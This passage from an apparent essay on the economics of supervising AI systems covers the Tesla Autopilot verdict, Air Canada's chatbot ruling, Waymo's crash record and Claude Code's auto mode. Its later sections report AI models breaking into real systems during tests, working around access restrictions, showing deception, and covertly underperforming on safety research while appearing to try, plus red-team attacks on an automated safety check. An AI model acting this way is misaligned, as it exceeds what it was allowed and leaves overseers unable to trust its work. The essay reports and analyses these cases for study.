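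In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

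McGee's share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million, but the punitive damages added more than twice that. If the jury had blamed Tesla for everything and awarded no punitive damages, the company would have owed $129 million, a little over half of what it owes now. Electrek argues that McGee trusted Autopilot because of Tesla's marketing, and that the jury was punishing Tesla for overselling it. That may be right, but the jury didn't give its reasons. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm supporting Tesla's appeal, points out that the jury made no specific findings about how blameworthy Tesla was.

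According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the car was defective because it lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The camera concerns the supervisor rather than the driving, so a seller that relies on its customers to watch the system may also have to make sure they do, which costs money and makes the product less relaxing to use.

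The Chamber and a trade association of insurers argue that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and the Chamber says no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It calls heavy damages for obvious human error an "innovation tax." Its members would benefit from a narrower rule, but McGee's use of the accelerator does make it harder to blame the software for the crash.

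Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation. The Chamber's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The table shows what Tesla would owe under the outcomes the briefs propose.

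| Outcome of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Court upholds the verdict | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's compensatory share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages capped at the same amount as that share | $43 million | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $43 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 |

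Tesla is better off sharing the fault with McGee than paying the full $129 million only if the punitive damages are below $86 million. Even the three-to-one cap that the states propose as a fallback wouldn't bring them that low. But a company with sole responsibility might face punitive damages too, so this comparison probably understates how much McGee's share of the fault saved Tesla.

The protection is also less certain because the maker holds much of the evidence about what the system did. In October 2025, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The law could still change in Tesla's favor. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

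### Who answers for an AI agent?

The first well-known case about a chatbot's mistake involved a much smaller sum. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It wrongly said passengers could claim the discount after they traveled, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

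Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to the chatbot and to the customer. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, picked out the paragraph containing that remark as one of the two most important. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, which would have left the customer to supervise the chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

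The decision does not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private law mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis superficial. But its reasoning about customers is hard to dispute when the company never told them to check the information it gave them. A driver who has read repeated warnings to watch the road has a weaker case than Moffatt had.

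California has since ruled out the first of Air Canada's arguments by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, such as a person who should have caught the mistake. If anything, that last defense gives the seller of an agent a reason to keep a human reviewer in the process, as long as the reviewer works for somebody else.

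When an agent harms a third party, its seller can blame the customer who reviewed the agent's work, as Tesla does with its drivers. If the customer is a firm, it can discipline the employee who reviewed the work, but it generally still has to pay damages.

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight for some uses whether or not it saves money. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes understanding the system's limits, staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregarding its output and stopping it. The oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. But when a system identifies people by their faces or other biometric data,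 in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but earlier that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 treats overreliance as a foreseeable problem that the maker has to design for, much as the plaintiffs in Benavides did, but it does not specify who pays when an overseer misses something.

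The damages in a case like Moffatt's are small, but so is the cost of checking a chatbot's answer. If an employee paid $25 an hour takes two minutes to check each answer, a check costs 83 cents, and the $650.88 in damages would pay for about 780 of them. If fewer than one answer in 780 leads to a loss of that size, the airline saves money by leaving the answers unchecked and paying for the mistakes. For an agent that moves large sums of money, checking could easily be cheaper.

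### Crash costs and wages

For cars, crash damages are small compared with a safety driver's wages. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated that crashes in 2019 cost the country $340 billion in medical care, property damage, lost work and other economic losses. Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles that year, so crashes cost about 10 cents a mile on average. Including the value of lives lost and of living with injuries raises the total to $1.37 trillion, or 42 cents a mile.

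A safety driver costs $1.67 a mile at the wage and speed used earlier, which is far more than the company would save even if the driver relieved it of the whole 10 cents. Inflation since 2019 and the higher risk of collisions in city traffic narrow the gap, but it remains large. The company also wouldn't save the whole 10 cents, because it generally has to pay for its employee's mistakes.

A safety driver can still be worth the wages by preventing crashes. If the driver prevented every crash, the savings would cover the wages once the software would otherwise have caused $1.67 in crash losses per mile. That is about 16 times the average economic loss per mile, or four times the average if deaths and injuries count at their full value. Early test software may well be that dangerous, and a company can also lose its permit after a bad crash. As the software improves, the driver prevents fewer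 crashes for the same wages.

The calculation is different when the customer supervises. In the spring of 2026, Tesla's customers were driving 29 million supervised miles a day, or 10.6 billion a year. At the average economic loss of 10 cents a mile, crashes over that distance would cost about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Tesla earns from monthly subscriptions to the system. At present, most of that cost falls on drivers, their insurers and the victims. Tesla would not be liable for all of it even without a supervisor, since other people cause many crashes, and its cars may crash less than average. But leaving liability with the driver could still save Tesla a large fraction of the product's income.

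Occasional large verdicts don't cancel this advantage. A $243 million judgment like Benavides every year would cost Tesla about 2.3 cents per supervised mile. The same amount would pay for safety drivers on those miles for only ten days. The risk is that such verdicts become common. Electrek reports that Tesla faces up to $14.5 billion in lawsuits, which is about 14 years of income from the monthly subscriptions, although companies rarely pay everything plaintiffs ask for.

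Liability therefore makes supervised autonomy more valuable to companies that sell private cars, and Wentworth's argument leaves this out. Liability also raises the price Tesla would have to charge owners for unsupervised driving. The figures above imply about 6,000 supervised miles a year per subscriber. If Tesla had to cover average crash costs for that distance, it would need about $50 a month more from each owner to break even on the change. An owner willing to pay $300 a month to stop watching the road would easily cover the higher price, but one willing to pay only $130 would not.

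### Waymo's crash record

A driverless company has no supervisor to blame, but it can reduce its liability by having fewer crashes. Insurance claims are a good measure of liability because they record what other people demand from the company. Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, compared the claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 or so expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 or so expected. Two is a very small number, but even seven injury claims would have been 73% fewer than expected.

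Waymo's later analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the claims study. It found that the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo produced this analysis alone, while Swiss Re supplied the human benchmark for the claims study. The two injury percentages also measure different things, since a car can be in a crash that leads to no claim against its owner.

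*Regulating Robotaxis*, a law-review article otherwise skeptical of the industry, examines an earlier Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles. It notes that Waymo reported its own crashes and that the rates used for human drivers are debatable, but it does not dispute that the cars are safer in routine driving. The article also cites an early independent study in San Francisco that found a much smaller difference, with 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for Uber trips. That comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo must report its crashes by law, while human drivers often don't report theirs.

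According to the article, it is too early to judge Waymo's record on fatal crashes, which are so rare that comparing their rates takes an enormous amount of driving, as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Fatal crashes also lead to the largest verdicts, so the part of Waymo's liability that matters most is the least certain.

If crash costs fall in proportion to injury crashes, a car with 82% fewer injury crashes has crash costs of about 2 cents a mile instead of 10. A company that pays the full 2 cents still pays less than one that pays a third of an average human driver's crash costs, or about 3.4 cents. The drop in crash costs, about 8.5 cents a mile, would also slightly exceed the 7 cents that Waymo's remote agents cost in the earlier estimate.

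Juries may treat a company more harshly than a human driver, which would reduce the saving. Because Waymo has 82% fewer crashes, its average crash would have to cost between five and six times as much as a human driver's to erase the advantage. The Benavides jury multiplied Tesla's share of the damages by more than five, which shows that a single case can see an increase of about that size, at least when jurors decide that a company deserves punishment.

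Waymo's record compares driverless cars with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer when the safety drivers left. The same cars might have crashed even less with an attentive person on board. But if human error costs 10 cents a mile and Waymo has removed most of that, a safety driver who prevented every remaining crash would save the company only about 2 cents for each $1.67 in wages.

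## Are firms pushed to remove the supervisor, and does that make AI safer?

A taxi company with reliable self-driving software pays its safety drivers far more than they save it in crash costs, so it has a strong reason to remove them. A firm whose customers do the supervising has less reason, because it doesn't pay for the supervision. Some writers still expect firms to face pressure to remove the supervisor in almost every use of AI. If they are right, the effect on safety depends on whether firms wait until their systems are safe enough to run unsupervised.

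### Tools and agents

The independent researcher Gwern set out the general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern expects buyers to prefer "agent AI", which acts for itself, to "tool AI", which gives advice and leaves every action to a person. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, since it suggests a route but doesn't drive. Gwern was replying to people who hoped to make AI safe by building only tool AI.

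Gwern's main economic reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for a decision, a faster algorithm can at most double the system's speed. The person becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. If an AI takes 50 minutes over a task and a person takes 10 minutes to approve the result, skipping the approval would make the work 1.2 times as fast. Once the AI needs only 5 minutes, skipping the approval would make the work three times as fast.

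But the approval costs ten minutes' wages in both cases, so a firm that cares only about labor costs is under no more pressure than before. The pressure is much greater for a firm that has to act before its rivals. Gwern's best examples come from trading and war. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without really checking them.

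Supervisors can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", a person plays with the help of a chess program. The person chose most of the moves in the 1990s, but later mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act. That is true only if the agent has learned when to decline, and firms often keep a supervisor because they doubt that it has.

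Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the removal of supervisors, and aviation shows how long they can do so. Gwern doubts that pilots who oversee an autopilot make flying safer overall, yet regulators still require two of them on large airliners. Firms also face little financial pressure to remove a supervisor who serves many customers at once. Two pilots who each earn $150 an hour cost $2 an hour per passenger on a plane carrying 150 people, while a lone taxi passenger has to cover the driver's whole wage.

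### A company that wants to automate whole jobs

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that AI that replaces workers will inevitably beat AI that assists them, because human effort limits how much assisted work anyone can do. They have a commercial interest in this argument, as they founded Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025 whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practice tasks such as debugging an application, and sells them to leading AI labs.

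Their example is cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no human workers. The example leaves out the arrangement Waymo uses. If one person looked after 20 robots and helped when one got stuck, the owner would save 95% of the labor and still employ supervisors.

*Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) measures the company's market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Supervised agents could capture much of that too. In the earlier example of an hour-long task, an agent saved 35 minutes' wages even though a person checked every output. The same proportion of American wages would be $10.5 trillion a year. Total wages therefore show how much automation might be worth, but not that most of this value is available only without supervision.

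The founders also recognized why coding agents still needed supervisors. They wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that engineers had to keep the agents on "a very short leash". Labs can automatically test whether an agent's code works, but they find it much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether the agent understood a vague request. The founders argue that nobody can know whether an agent is fit to work independently until someone can grade these qualities.

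In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the claim that the outcome is inevitable. Renewable energy once cost far more than fossil fuels, but subsidies and early investment made it competitive, and Drago thinks AI that assists people could follow the same path. The comparison shows that governments and investors can overcome a market pressure, but it also suggests that doing so takes a lot of money, which means the pressure is real. Drago co-founded the company Workshop Labs, so both sides of this dispute have products to promote.

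A system's design also affects how useful supervision is. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes a radiology system that left doctors to choose between the software's best guess and their own judgment. Its developers had built it to automate a task, although radiologists do much more than that. A system designed to work with radiologists might have made supervision more useful and given hospitals less reason to drop it.

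### RAND's growth model

Tobias Sytsma of RAND estimated what an entire economy would gain from autonomous AI. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can replace workers and multiply. In Tool World, output is

K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α),

where K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and α is capital's share of income, about a third. AI can raise output only by helping researchers improve A. In Agent World, L becomes L + ωN, where N is the number of AI agents and ω, between 1 and 10, is the number of human workers each agent is worth.

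Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different assumptions about matters such as the computing power an agent needs.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Autonomous AI therefore adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.65 times as large.

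Much of this result is built into the model. The number of human workers grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year, while the number of agents can grow as fast as the economy can pay for computers. For this reason, Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising.

The model also leaves out supervised autonomy, because the AI in Tool World can't do any work of its own. Suppose every worker instead supervised four agents, each as productive as a person. Labor would quadruple, and with α at a third, output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level. That one-time gain is larger than the 20-year gap at the median growth rates, although it assumes there is enough computing power for all those agents. So the 3.8 points measure the value of letting AI do work at all, and we can infer little from them about what firms gain by removing the person who checks it.

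One finding does resemble Wentworth's threshold. In the model, when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, the economy gained little, but when they made up more than 90%, they added at least 25 percentage points to yearly growth by 2045. The model assumes that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and only an enormous number of AI researchers can make up for that.

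Sytsma also assumes that the problem of making agents safe is already solved, so the estimate is an upper limit on the benefit. Even in this model, staying with assistive AI until 2045 would be the better choice if it brought safety benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. Sytsma considers that a fairly low bar when the risk is a catastrophe. But no single firm would bear all the harm from a catastrophe, so firms have a stronger reason to press ahead with agents than society does.

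### Paying for each resolved case

Some pricing schemes reward suppliers for keeping people out of the work. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023, charging 99 cents for each case the agent resolved without a human and nothing for cases it passed to an employee. Its rival Zendesk announced a similar scheme in 2024. If a client receives 10,000 inquiries a month, a supplier charging 99 cents per resolved case earns $4,950 if its agent resolves half of them and $6,930 if it resolves 70%.

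Traditional software pricing has the opposite effect. A supplier that charges for each employee who uses its software loses revenue when an AI agent replaces some of those employees.

Per-case pricing also shows that a firm can profit from partial automation long before it can handle rare cases. Each inquiry is a separate job, so the supplier's income rises steadily with the share it resolves. The mortgage start-up couldn't sell its product this way because most of its loans still needed a person.

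The weakness is in what counts as resolved. Intercom counts a case if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. By that standard, Jake Moffatt's case would probably have counted as resolved and incurred a fee even though Air Canada's chatbot misled him, because he accepted its answer and bought a ticket.

### What users let Claude Code do

Users also loosen supervision, even when nobody pays them to. As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of runs went from under 25 minutes without a stop to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust explains part of it and that its models could already handle more autonomy than people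 gave them.

People were also less involved when the work was harder. Among businesses that built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so most mistakes could be undone. These figures come from Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic can't see checks its customers carry out elsewhere.

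In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers and small teams. Instead of the user approving each action, a second AI system checks it and blocks it if it looks destructive or irreversible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission checks switched off.

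To compare the new check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the request had changed. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
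| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Adding the testers' approval to auto mode would have raised that only to 89.6%, so the time they spent supervising would have added almost no safety. The testers also got worse with practice, blocking about 17% of the commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Data from real sessions also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The same problem affects the finding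 that business teams using auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests.

People supervised much better when they had something substantial to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Removing approvals for single actions while keeping plan reviews may reduce safety only slightly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

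### GM, Ford and Klarna

Tesla removed most of the monitors from its robotaxis during 2026, but three other large companies seem to have gone the other way.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition. Mary Barra, its chief executive, also said that running a taxi fleet was expensive and not GM's core business. GM moved the engineering work to driver assistance, which already brought in subscription revenue.

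GM gave up the taxis but still aims to remove the supervisor. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, plans to automate long highway trips first, then main roads and city centers, and GM could offer a robotaxi service once the system works in enough places (Sina Finance, *通用汽车高管：公司目前主攻乘用车自动驾驶技术*, 2026). *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) also describes this move from personal cars to robotaxis. In October, GM extended its plans for "eyes-off" driving to pickups and SUVs (Compton, *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, 2026). It also hopes that its cars will one day run errands with nobody inside (Chilton, *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You*, 2026).

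In October 2022, Ford withdrew from Argo AI, the self-driving company it owned jointly with Volkswagen, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Argo had failed to attract new investors. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford shifted spending to driver assistance and to Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away in some conditions.

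Farley's reason was about when the reward would come. Suppose driverless cars would be worth $10 billion to a company that wants a 15% yearly return. That is worth $6.6 billion today if the cars are three years away, but only $2.5 billion if they are ten years away. So a company can agree with Wentworth that most of the value lies in removing the driver and still reasonably sell something else in the meantime.

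Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna returned to partial automation and started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The recruits took the cases that customers didn't want a machine to handle, but Klarna did not put them in charge of checking the assistant, which was doing the work of more than 850 agents by late 2025.

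GM and Ford found the payoff too expensive or too distant, and Klarna found that customers disliked what they got. None of the three decided that supervised autonomy was the better product in the long run. Their decisions fit the model of Li and colleagues, in which it is often cheapest to leave part of the work to people. They also show that the pressure to remove people is strongest when a company is close to succeeding and its customers won't notice much difference.

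### Removing oversight too early

A company close to succeeding may misjudge how close it is. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. Eleven weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permit because of the accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. A safety driver would probably have realized that someone was under the car and kept it still, so supervision could have prevented the dragging.

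Waymo waited much longer before expanding and has a far better safety record, but its cars still fail in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Several cars made the same mistake because they run the same software, whereas if one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may well get it right.

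AI agents have done worse things while nobody was approving their actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

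Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal.

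These cases show what unsupervised agents may do, but they are weaker evidence that commercial pressure was to blame. The break-ins happened in tests, where no customer was demanding faster work. Step-by-step approval might not have stopped them, because a tester who believed the system had no internet access would have had little reason to refuse an attack on what looked like a practice target.

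### Reliability as a selling point

The same pressure could also make AI safer. A firm can profit from leaving a system unsupervised only if the system works well enough without help, so the developer has to make it trustworthy first. In the discussion of the follow-up essay on long tails, Wentworth suggested that alignment might be the hardest part of unlocking most of the economic value of very advanced AI. If so, developers would have to work on safety to capture that value.

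In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A business can't leave an agent unsupervised if it strays outside its task, so this fault would have reduced the model's commercial value as well as its safety. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

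Auto mode also supports this view. Anthropic needed a substitute for human approval before it could change the default, so it paid outsiders to attack the new check. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened the check. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the share should be lower in ordinary use. Waymo's low number of injury claims likewise benefits both the company and the public.

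In all these examples, the developer could see the fault and expected customers, insurers or regulators to see it too. The argument is much weaker for faults that stay hidden.

### Faults that buyers don't see

Suppose an agent makes a visible mistake in 2% of its tasks and each mistake costs the buyer $100, an average of $2 per task. Suppose it also has a hidden fault that appears once in a million tasks and does $10 million of damage, an average of $10 per task. A firm that gives the agent 50,000 tasks a year has a 95% chance of not seeing the hidden fault in a given year. The firm will pay more for an agent that makes fewer visible mistakes, even though the hidden fault does five times as much damage on average. If the damage falls on someone else, the firm may not pay to prevent it even when it knows about the fault.

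Wentworth illustrates the problem with an imaginary fire insurer that studies every large fire and prevents others like it. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of its fires, yet its expected losses are still infinite. This is because the probability of a claim of size x is proportional to 1/x^k, with k between 1 and 2. Every claim is finite, but very large claims are likely enough to make the average infinite. Readers objected that a real insurer can't lose more than its policies cover, which makes the average finite and may leave the company profitable. Wentworth agreed that most losses have a limit, and said the usual difficulty is the number of different rare failures rather than the size of any one.

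The objection removes the infinity, but the buyer still has a problem. When a company fixes common faults, its product looks safer, but the company also gets fewer warnings about the faults it hasn't found. Its customers may then stop checking when only the rare failures are left.

Even a firm that would bear the whole loss can miss such a failure. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then the largest high-speed trader of American shares, put faulty software into use and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Knight had a very strong financial reason to prevent this, but the fault came from how it installed the software, a step its tests didn't cover.

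Another participant in the discussion expected AI systems to make mistakes that might even cost lives, but thought that a system able to handle new situations well would also handle the long tail of rare cases. As a possible counterargument, the participant said that a system's abilities might carry over to new situations without the motives its developers intended.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes something close to this: its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as research into making AI more capable, but about 10% when they presented it as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks Astra would arguably have been right to openly refuse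 many of these tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. The problem is that it underperformed while appearing to try.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. So such a fault can appear as models become more capable, and a customer who compared only overall results would probably have preferred the newer model.

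A customer would also have found the fault very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of ruling out luck, they would need about 490 graded items of each kind to tell a 10% success rate from a 16% one. They would first have to suspect that the wording of the task mattered, because otherwise the poor results would just suggest that the work was difficult.

OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior, but its staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, an automated check was much better than people at spotting a dangerous command. People are poor at judging the fiftieth request in a row, but they may notice that something is wrong with work they understand well. A firm that removes all its supervisors because they are poor at reviewing requests also loses people who might notice such problems.

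Wentworth pointed out in the same discussion that liability can give firms a reason to care about rare harms, because it makes those who could have prevented harm to other people pay for it. But this works only if a victim discovers the harm and traces it to the system, and the company is able to pay. If an agent does poor research and nobody notices, there is no obvious victim who could sue.

More public information would help with some of this. Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. Much of the work that could contain hidden faults therefore happens where customers can't see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with measures of how well the company oversees its agents. Buyers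 could use these figures to choose between agents only if rival labs published comparable ones. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's.
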